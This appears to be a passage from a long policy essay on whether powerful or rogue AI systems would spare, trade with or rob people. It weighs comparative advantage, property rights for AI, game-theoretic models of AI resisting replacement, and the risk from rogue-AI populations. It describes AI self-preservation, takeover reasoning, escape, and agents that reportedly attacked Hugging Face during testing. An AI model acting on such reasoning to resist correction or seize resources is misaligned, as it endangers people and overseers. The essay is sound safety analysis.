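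Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects this use of comparative advantage in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, but first gives an example of how the principle works. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both work less, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

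Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but a horse is worth keeping for work only if it earns more than its hay costs. The United States had about 20 million horses in the 1910s and fewer than 5 million by 1960. People need food too, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites an argument by Matthew Barnett that AI systems could drive wages below what a person needs to live on, because the systems have no such minimum.

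Thompson also assumes in the footnote that the AI's attention is scarce. If the AI can run another copy of itself to watch over the mine, it gives up only the chips and electricity that the copy uses, so it would hire people only if they cost less than those.

Even where an AI would profit from hiring people, it might gain more by seizing what they have, which Ricardo's theorem assumes neither side can do. His countries can only trade or not trade, so at worst Sylvania goes on working 50 hours. In an example from the online essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets an extra hamburger and the AI saves 10 joules. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person would use to make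 the video, it could make 500 videos itself.

Suppose the person makes 100 videos a day. Trade saves the AI enough energy to make 50 more videos a day, while taking the person's energy supply would give it enough for 50,000. On these numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing the supply for a day is worth as much to the AI as a day's trade. If the AI could keep the supply for longer, it would accept worse odds.

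Countries are rarely in this position. According to the essay, hardly any country is better than another at everything, and certainly not by such a margin. Most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Governments also fear losses and have to persuade their own citizens to fight. An AI might face none of these obstacles. So an AI can use comparative advantage to work out how best to use people who will be there anyway, but not to decide whether to keep them.

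### Raid or trade on the American frontier

Yudkowsky mentions that Europeans in North America faced this choice. They could trade with Native Americans, but the land was sometimes worth more to them than anything its inhabitants could sell. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Anderson and McChesney modelled the decision each side faced. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they argued that it depended on the relative costs of fighting and bargaining.

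In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and then the treaties stopped. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* describes the standing army as the turning point. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Once the federal government had a permanent army, settlers could lobby it to seize the land for them. Bargaining also became harder as the frontier moved west, because the peoples of the Plains followed the bison and had less clearly defined land rights than the farming peoples of the East.

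The history of the Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now Canada, gives this explanation some support. They lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, attribute the peace partly to the weakness of the state there. The Acadians could expect little military help, so they would have had to fight and fund any war themselves. By contrast, in 1665 the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers to Quebec, which had about 3,200 colonists, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks.

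More recent evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the army was the main cause of frontier violence. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. They used mine discoveries to identify places that settlers reached early, and found that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflicts. The killings stopped when state institutions arrived. But there were also fewer deaths where a tribe was militarily strong and well organized, which fits the simpler idea that people attack less when they expect to suffer for it.

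Treaties were often far from free exchange. Suppose a people value their land at 100 and expect an 80% chance of losing it in a war that would also do them 10 worth of other damage. Fighting is then worth 20 − 10, or 10, so they would accept as little as 10 for the land. Anything that makes war look worse for them lowers that price further. In the model in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020), settlers use violence before negotiating for this reason. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the government had used its military strength to pay less for land. A strong AI might likewise prefer buying to stealing and still pay people next to nothing. Thompson leaves out this outcome by considering only theft and purchase at the market price.

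The newcomers' aims also mattered. European fur traders needed Native hunters, so they had much to lose from war. A farmer who wanted to plough the land himself had little need for the people living on it or, in terms of the village, his *s* was higher than his *T*.

### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

Some governments already depend less on their people's work because oil or minerals pay for much of what they do. Their rulers therefore have less to gain from a healthy and educated population. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*, and Drago and Laine use them as a model of what might happen when AI can replace most workers. They expect governments and companies to lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, and call this the intelligence curse. They are mainly concerned with organizations that people run, but an AI in charge of a territory would have the same incentive.

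Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. They think a similar reliance on taxes from AI companies would be a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

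But these countries treat their people very differently, so the source of a state's money can't be the whole explanation. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, deaths in infancy alone were still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263.

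Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s Oman's rulers faced an organized movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used oil money to win people over. Oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that did not. Separatist movements, which want to leave a country rather than take it over, had no such effect. Earlier studies disagreed about whether oil money helps or harms ordinary people. Most found harm, but many compared oil states with countries that were equally rich for other reasons, which makes the oil states look worse than they should.

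Norway is a different kind of exception. It was already a stable democracy with an effective civil service when it found oil, and its voters can still remove a government that neglects them. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund.

In both Oman and Norway, ordinary people had leverage over their rulers that did not depend on the taxes they paid. Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work as well against a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots and put down uprisings with autonomous drones. They also note that a ruler who buys off a rebellion can return to repression later. An AI that ruled without human officials or soldiers would be even harder to threaten, because nobody serving it could change sides.

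Equatorial Guinea's rulers neglected most of their people but had no reason to remove them, because most of the oil lies under the sea and nobody's farm was in the way. An AI that needed only a few mines and data centres might neglect people in the same way. An AI that wanted all the farmland or sunlight would have a reason to remove them.

### Paying an AI to do less harm

Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to anything people own. Such an AI would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. He suggests people could pay it to stop. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours can reach a bargain if the costs of making and enforcing it are low enough. Suppose an AI's waste heat is killing a river. If cooling the water would cost the AI $1 million and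 losing the river would cost people $1 billion, any payment between those sums would leave both better off. Thompson adds that the worse the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

People could have a strong reason to pay an AI and still have nothing it wants. Money is useful to an AI only if it buys something the AI wants, and a self-sufficient AI can make what it needs. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with sunlight. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for us. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Nor could anyone get $77 by selling him a biscuit, unless he wanted that biscuit and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

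An AI strong enough to take people's land and metals would not need to trade for them, and it would have no use for human labour. Some AI systems might want something that only willing people can give, such as honest approval, and people would then have a lot to trade. But an AI that wanted people's approval would not be indifferent to them.

People could also offer peace. If they could still damage the AI's data centres and a fight would cost it $5 million, it would do better to spend $1 million cooling the river. This bargain could work even if the AI needed nothing people make, but only while people could hurt it. An AI might become self-sufficient well before it became invulnerable, and it would have a reason to make such a deal until it was invulnerable.

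## Whether AI systems would need human law, and whether they can be given a stake

The owner of a factory that ran without workers would still need courts. The owner would want customers to pay their bills, banks to return deposits and strangers to stay out of the building, and all of this depends on institutions that most people respect most of the time. An AI system that no longer needed human labour might need the same things, and would then have something to lose if human institutions broke down.

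A stake in human law differs from a stake in what people produce. Machines that can farm and mine reduce an AI's need for farmers and miners, but they don't settle disputes about who owns the farm. The FDLR, by contrast, needed the villagers of Basile but ran its own courts. An AI would likewise lose its stake in human law if AI systems could keep order among themselves without it.

### One law for people and machines

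In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones that were easy to kill. In "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that they should want capable, law-abiding robots instead. He also disagreed with a group of experts he had just met, most of whom thought it very important for robots to have the right values. He argued that someone who had to move abroad would choose a country for its cheap goods, low crime and demand for their skills, not for its answers to a survey about values.

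Hanson expected robots eventually to become so capable that people could offer them little useful work. He compared people in that position to pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who care mainly that the locals respect their property. He thought people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time if the robots used the same law among themselves as with people.

Hanson did not explain in detail why powerful AI systems would keep obeying that law, but two reasons are fairly clear. An AI that wanted to rob people would need allies strong enough to defeat everyone who might defend the law, and any AI it tried to recruit could report it. Even after a successful robbery, the robbers would be uneasy, because their now smaller group would have shown itself willing to rob its weakest members.

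Suppose ten equally strong AI systems own 9 units of property each, and people own 10 units between them. If the AIs divide up people's property, each goes from 9 units to 10. An AI that joins in gains 1 unit and puts 10 at risk, so it should refuse if the robbery creates more than a one-in-ten chance that it will later lose everything in the same way. If people instead own half of the 100 units, each AI can double its wealth by joining in, and it should refuse only if that chance is above one in two. So robbing people would be less tempting if AI systems owned nearly everything than if people owned half.

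The calculation assumes that robbing people would make AI systems afraid of one another. It might not if the victims were easy to tell apart from everyone else, because the robbers could then treat the robbery as a one-off. People would be safer if the two groups were harder to separate, for instance because many kinds of AI worked alongside people in companies and the same laws covered them all. Human majorities may also spare minorities partly out of sympathy, and AI systems might have less of it.

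### Whether every AI would fear being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which comes to about $1 trillion without federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks that affection for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but that the main reason is fear for property in general. If people expected more seizures, they would stop working and investing. He compares this with Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years. (Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't take all the blame.)

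This argument would hold even if human labour became worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends, because an AI with savings would still lose by making ownership unsafe. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, since nobody could then threaten it. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%, an estimate that predates most of this year's progress.

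Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI may well end up in control, or that several may combine into one. But even if there were many AI systems that needed property law, they argue, those systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradiction, just as nobody concludes that a man is a thief because he takes eggs from his hens.

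AI systems might also have ways of trusting each other that people can't share. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, or build a third that both trusted to represent them. A person invited to help design that third AI couldn't tell an honest design from a dishonest one. They compare a future in which people own most things and AI systems do all the thinking to a city of humans whose laws put mice in charge. Nobody could say when the city's humans would take over, but the mice wouldn't stay in charge.

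Assadi answers some of this. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspection may reveal little, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also borrows Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. Ants could clean pipes for us if we could explain the job, whereas AI systems can talk to people. Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet he is safe from it.

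But the ice cream seller and Amazon's shareholders are all people living under one legal system, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. One of Assadi's historical cases also supports the other side. He argues that when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land, other tribes stopped trusting its offers, which made later wars worse. White landowners, though, had little reason to fear losing their own land, and American property law went on working for them.

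The disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems would see a person's ownership as the same kind of thing as their own. The two would be hard to separate if pension funds and AI systems both held shares in a company that owned a data centre. Assadi thinks people are more likely to lose their property if a separate and very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a gradual start only postpones the change, as it would in the city of mice.

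### An AI that cannot control its helpers

An AI might also hold back because conquest would require help it couldn't trust. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models a world where any agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that wants paperclips starts with no power, and would gain by becoming stronger as long as each increase let it seize more resources than the increase used up. But Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on another AI that specializes in the task. A specialist in gaining power would be stronger than the paperclip AI, want something different and have a use for every available resource. The paperclip AI would face the same control problem that people face with AI, and would lose even the metal it already had. So it never switches the specialist on and keeps buying its metal, which leaves people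 no worse off than if it didn't exist.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could solve this by giving its helper the goal of fetching metal. He doubts it, because a helper that was never quite sure it had finished would keep gathering power and using up resources. He is less sure about an AI that could strengthen itself while keeping its original goal, and writes that the danger returns if this is possible. Copies of one AI presumably come close to this already, since they start with the same goals, and the agents at OpenAI cooperated even when doing so left them worse off. But none of those agents was building something stronger than itself.

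The result also depends on how certain the betrayal is. Suppose the AI has 10 units of metal, a loyal helper would bring it 1,000, and a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. An AI that values every unit equally should switch the helper on if the chance of loyalty is above 1%.

The law professor Peter Salib makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, but warns that AI systems could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic without ever improving themselves. An AI that people had put in charge of weapons would not need to build a stronger AI to cause such harm.

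### How present law sets people and AI systems against each other

Hanson hoped that AI systems would come to share human law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving them a reason to do so by letting them make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their proposal is for AI systems that are partly misaligned, can reason strategically and are moderately powerful, meaning too strong for people to control reliably but not sure of winning a fight.

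Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to replace it, and the AI will have a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. Shutting down the AI therefore benefits the company but puts everyone at risk.

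Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game in which each side can either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI counts as an attack.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

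The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone too. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The model also treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein accept that a different order would produce a less grim game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. This order is probably wrong for some AI systems. An AI that only wanted to keep a certain file would be as satisfied with 3,000 as with 5,000, and would attack only if it expected to be attacked.

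Heavier punishment does little to change these payoffs, because an AI that expects deletion anyway has nothing more to lose. This is Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence again. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for something to offer the AI.

### Why a right to be left unharmed is not enough

The obvious offer is a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, similar to the laws that protect animals from cruelty. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time. They assign a payoff of 1,500 to an AI that obeys and 3,500 to the people who exploit it. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people go on exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

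Under this peace, the AI would do better to attack people if they became kinder and left it to its own projects. The peace is also fragile. To make the AI obey, people have to give up more than 1,000 of what they would win by attacking an AI that didn't fight back. They also have to keep more than 3,000 of it, or they would rather leave the AI alone. So the right can work only if such an attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that it fails at 3,999 in an otherwise identical situation.

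The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Every improvement in its treatment requires people to give something up, so they will always be tempted to reverse it. If AI systems are getting stronger, people have another reason to break the promise while they can still win.

### How contracts change the payoffs

A contract can leave both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In Salib and Goldstein's version of such a deal, each side gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if there is no deal. Without courts, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. With courts, the cheat has to pay compensation and legal costs and ends up with 2, so both sides do better to keep their word. A court can enforce the sale of a vaccine, and the two sides can make another deal the next day. A contract not to fight a war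 would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than 5,000, which is more than either could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just mean more deals are needed. That holds only for very patient traders. If *d* is the discount factor from one deal to the next, trading for ever is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only if *d* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth only 3,000. With one deal a day, 0.9994 means valuing next year's income at about 80% of this year's. An AI with secure rights might be that patient, and larger deals would make the condition easier to meet. An AI that expected a 50% chance of being shut down each year would be far less patient than that.

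Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace isn't guaranteed. Each side should trade if it expects the other to trade, but attack if it expects an attack. If trade is worth 5,100 to the AI, then given the table's other payoffs, it should attack if it sees more than about a 9% chance that people will. If trade is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless that chance is above 83%. Salib and Goldstein think that the long-run gains from trade would be enormous and that granting rights publicly would help convince AI systems that people meant to trade.

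They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Contracts are useless to an AI whose owner can take whatever it earns, so the proposal includes property rights. The right to sue over harm matters too, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants couldn't get it back, so they grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants at all. Assadi expects this kind of spreading damage, which happened in Portugal because the victims owed money to other people.

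If AI systems owned property, courts could also fine them, with larger fines for more serious offences, or bar them from a trade. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. They would not grant AI systems a right to privacy or to unlimited copying.

### When there is less to trade

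All of this requires people to have something to sell. AI systems could buy people's land and machines, but only once. After that, the peace would depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, but add that much depends on what the AI is short of. An AI that is short of chips can save some by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. This is where they differ most from Assadi, whose argument would still hold if nobody wanted to hire a human.

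Assadi also expects property rights to improve alignment, because a company could recover its costs only from an AI that chose to share its wages. That would give companies a reason to build AI systems that are generous to their makers, but not necessarily to anyone else.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Salib whether trade might bring war closer. If Filan paid an AI in chips to treat a mole on his back, the AI could use the chips to get better at fighting before it treated the mole. And if both sides could see that AI systems would one day have no use for people, each would want to strike first, and war might start now.

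Salib agreed that war would come early if both sides could see a near date at which trade would stop being worthwhile, and said Filan should be "medium worried". But he argued that people and countries usually behave as though their dealings could go on indefinitely. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but finds it cheaper to buy the coffee. He said it matters only that the end is not obvious. Filan asked whether, in that case, nobody should try to find out when it would come. Salib thought it was better on balance to know, because people could make rights conditional on rules that slowed AI progress and kept trade going for longer.

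Salib and Goldstein also respond to the worry that rights would make AI systems too strong. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights will almost certainly attack, so at worst, giving it rights would only delay the war. They concede that the delay could turn a war people might have won into one they would certainly lose.

The strength of this reply depends on whether war is almost certain without rights. If it is, and people would lose half the time, the chance of defeat without rights is about 50%. If rights prevent that war but leave a 6% chance that the AI grows strong enough to win a later one and does so, granting them cuts the chance of defeat to 6%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 10%, the chance of defeat without them is 5%, and granting rights makes defeat slightly more likely.

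People could also try to keep enough power to deter AI systems from attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency switch for powerful AI systems, which would discourage an attack even if it worked only some of the time. They also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems took over. Both would restrain an AI through fear, whether or not it owned anything.

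### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems become moderately powerful, and preferably well before. Paying a weak AI would mean giving up its free labor, so an AI might take early rights as a sincere sign of peace. Rights granted only once AI systems had become frightening would look more like a concession under threat. They see little danger in acting early, since people could still control weak AI systems that had rights.

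The best objection they can think of is that people might find it hard to take the rights back. They reply that if an AI tried to seize power and failed, people would quickly agree that sharing the world with AI systems was no longer safe, and the rights would not stop them from acting. That reassures people but not the AI systems, whose rights would last only until a bad enough scare. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade would make people reluctant to end the trade, but a frightened public might not consider those gains.

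### AI systems that have already escaped

A rogue AI would have trouble claiming any of these rights. To hold a bank account or bring a lawsuit, it would have to identify itself, and its developer could then ask a court to hand it back. If it had copied itself, the court would also have to decide whether the copies were one owner or many. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems.

A rogue AI could still do business illegally. Filan observed in his interview with Salib that reputation is enough to make many small deals work without courts. Salib agreed, adding that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly. A rogue AI with regular customers and a hoard of cryptocurrency would lose something if its market collapsed. But its stake, like North Korea's, would be limited to one market.

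The proposal would mainly work on AI systems that hadn't escaped yet. Fewer would escape if they could earn money legally and spend it on their own projects, because they would have less reason to. Those that escaped anyway would tend to be the ones that wanted something money couldn't buy, or that people would never sell them. Rights could make the rogue population smaller but, on average, harder to bargain with.

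Governments could offer an amnesty to rogue AI systems that gave themselves up, but they would have to avoid teaching other systems that escape is rewarded. The peace agreement in eastern Congo apparently led people to conclude that rebellion is rewarded. Many rogue systems would also have to stop copying themselves, which might be the condition they were least willing to accept.

AI systems that own property might help to catch rogue ones. If every AI could lose its rights because of one rogue AI's attack, those with savings would have a strong reason to report that AI. But an AI that could lose everything because of another AI's crime would also be less able to count on its savings, so it would have less reason to obey the law to protect them.

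## Whether a lasting rogue-AI population would be worse in kind than organized crime

Even if rogue AIs have no stake in the host society and nobody finds a way to give them one, living with them might be no worse than living with gangs. A thousand rogue systems that stole card numbers and had no other goal would probably do less damage than the Sicilian mafia. Whether the AIs' lack of a stake matters depends on the worst thing such a population might do.

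### What "tolerable" already costs

The organized crime that societies put up with kills many people. The *Research Brief on Transnational Organized Crime* (2026), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), estimates that criminal groups committed about 95,000 homicides a year between 2000 and 2023. Armed conflicts killed about 92,000 people a year in the same period. UNODC calls its homicide estimate rough, and some killings appear in both counts. Among homicides for which countries recorded the circumstances, criminal groups committed about 22% worldwide and half in the Americas. UNODC's earlier *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) estimated around 700,000 deaths between 2015 and 2021, or 100,000 a year.

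These figures exclude deaths from trafficked drugs. UNODC quotes an estimate that crime of all kinds costs Latin America and the Caribbean about 3.4% of GDP.

The number of people organized crime kills depends heavily on relations between gangs. According to UNODC, the parts of São Paulo that the PCC dominated had fewer violent crimes. In Ecuador, where drug gangs were fighting for control, homicides rose by 407% between 2016 and 2022. So the harm from tolerating organized crime can change a lot within one country in a few years.

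Haiti is close to the worst that gangs have done to a country in recent times. By 2024 they controlled about 85% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and had seized ports and border crossings. They depend on Haiti as much as any gang depends on its surroundings, yet they still wrecked much of it. But other countries still function and can send food, money and police, and Haitians could rebuild.

### Damage that nobody can repair

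A population of offenders is worse *in kind* than organized crime if there is a real chance that it will do damage from which society as a whole cannot recover. This is a demanding test, since Europe recovered even from the Black Death, which probably killed more than a third of its people in the middle of the 14th century. The chance must be real because almost anything is conceivable, and a chance of one in a trillion a year would not be worth worrying about.

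The average yearly loss is not a good measure of the risk when the damage is like this. A yearly chance of 1 in 86,000 that all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive die averages about 95,000 deaths a year, the same as organized crime's homicides. In a world with that risk and no gangs, a century would almost certainly pass without a death from either extinction or organized crime, so crime statistics would not show the risk beforehand.

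Becker's approach to crime assumes that the public can weigh the harm of offences against the cost of policing. In practice, the public finds the right balance partly by trial and error. A town that hires too few officers has more burglaries the next year and can then hire more officers. Nobody could make such a correction after the kind of damage at issue with rogue AI.

### Small chances over many years

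Take a thousand groups, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of causing irreparable damage, and assume that what one group does has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of them does it in a given year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000

which is about 1%. Over ten years the chance is about 10%, and over fifty years about 39%. Each group is very safe taken singly. But an endemic population is permanent, so the risk comes round again every year.

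Ten groups with a 1 in 1,000 chance each again give a yearly total of about 1%, and the totals over ten and fifty years are about the same as before. A hundredth as many groups are therefore just as dangerous if each is a hundred times less restrained.

In a real population, some groups would be more cautious than others. Suppose 990 of the thousand groups are cautious, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million each, and the other ten have a chance of 1 in 1,000 each. If police shut down all 990 cautious groups, the total yearly risk would fall only from about 1.01% to 1.00%, whereas shutting down the other ten would remove 99% of it. Evidence that most rogue AIs are petty thieves would therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous the population is, and a stake in society that restrained nearly all of them would not be enough.

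Routine policing might not find the right ten, either. It tends to catch careless or greedy offenders, and a system that intended something much worse could have good reason to commit no crimes in the meantime.

These probabilities are invented only to show how the total depends on them. Nobody knows the real ones, which could be far lower.

### When the groups are copies of one another

The assumption that each group acts separately is roughly true of human gangs but not of copies of one AI model. The copies share the same training, so in the same situation they are likely to reach similar conclusions without conspiring.

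The effect of similarity among AI systems depends on how many systems it takes to do the damage. If one is enough, similarity makes disaster less likely for a given level of individual risk. For example, if a thousand copies all make the same decision, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding on disaster, the total risk is also 1 in 100,000. If a thousand groups with that same chance decided independently, the total risk would be about 1%.

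Suppose instead that a hundred systems must act together to do the damage, and that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. If a thousand systems decide separately, about ten will try each year, and there is almost no chance that a hundred will. If they always make the same decision, there is a 1% chance each year that all thousand will try.

Similarity also makes a record without catastrophes harder to interpret. A thousand independent gangs that have done nothing terrible for ten years supply 10,000 gang-years of evidence. A thousand copies of an AI with the same record supply much less, because a single situation they have not yet met might set them all off.

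On the other hand, investigators who catch one copy of a rogue AI learn about all the others. The developer will usually still have the original model and can test it for weaknesses as often as it likes, whereas police have never had a copy of a gang leader's mind to test.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of AI systems acting together. It doesn't clearly show that copies think alike, because the agents were reading one another's messages and a few refused.

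Shared weaknesses could harm the defenders too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) that when many products rely on one AI model, a flaw in it exposes all of them. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If banks and power companies all used the same model for protection, a rogue AI that found a way past it at one company could get past it at the others.

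### How much one actor can destroy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's imaginary history, a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough to make one. People who wanted revenge or ransom, or who were curious to see what would happen, would then destroy many cities.

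Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter. Societies live with them now because one such person can do only limited harm.

Two of Bostrom's examples show how much depends on that limit. Both assume the same number of people who want to do harm. In one, a team of five people with moderate skills can build a single small nuclear bomb in a year, and most cities would probably survive. In the other, the same team can, with the same effort, make a disease that kills billions from a single release, and he expects civilization to last only a few years.

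Reducing the number of would-be attackers helps surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. That range spans about 13 doublings. If each doubling is equally likely, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome in only about one case in 13, or roughly 8%. And where one attacker is enough, a reduction does no good unless the number reaches zero, which never happens in an endemic population.

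The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would destroy civilization if they could, whereas a rogue AI with no stake in society merely lacks one reason not to. A system that wants to keep a file safe has no interest in killing billions of people, whether or not it needs them. The comparison with the residual applies only to rogue AIs whose goals would be easier to achieve after a catastrophe, or that would accept one as a side effect.

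Bostrom leaves open whether a technology this dangerous lies ahead, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. His main remedies are much stronger global governance and policing that stops attacks before they happen. As an example of what this policing might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a neck tag that constantly transmits video and sound. The equivalent for rogue AIs would be to monitor what runs on the world's computers. That would be less intrusive than the neck tag, but much of private life also takes place on those computers.

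### Unrestrained but weak

A group without restraint does no harm unless it is also able to act, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts to spread disease showed. The 1 in 100,000 chance in the example could be made up of a 1 in 1,000 chance that a group tries and a 1 in 100 chance that it succeeds. Making success ten times less likely would cut the risk by as much as making attempts ten times rarer. It would also reduce the risk from every group, including those that nobody has found.

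Narayanan and Kapoor build much of their case on defences of this kind. They think developers can't make a model that refuses every harmful request, because harm depends on context that is often missing from the request. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and companies that sell dangerous biological materials can check their buyers. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

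Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to protect people against misaligned AI. They call the danger of a catastrophe from misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Further observations settled a similar question about an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. For example, if a robot sent for paperclips ignored traffic laws on the way, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

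The robot is a good answer to worries about systems that organizations adopt step by step, but a weaker answer to worries about rogue AIs, which don't wait for anyone to promote them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested.

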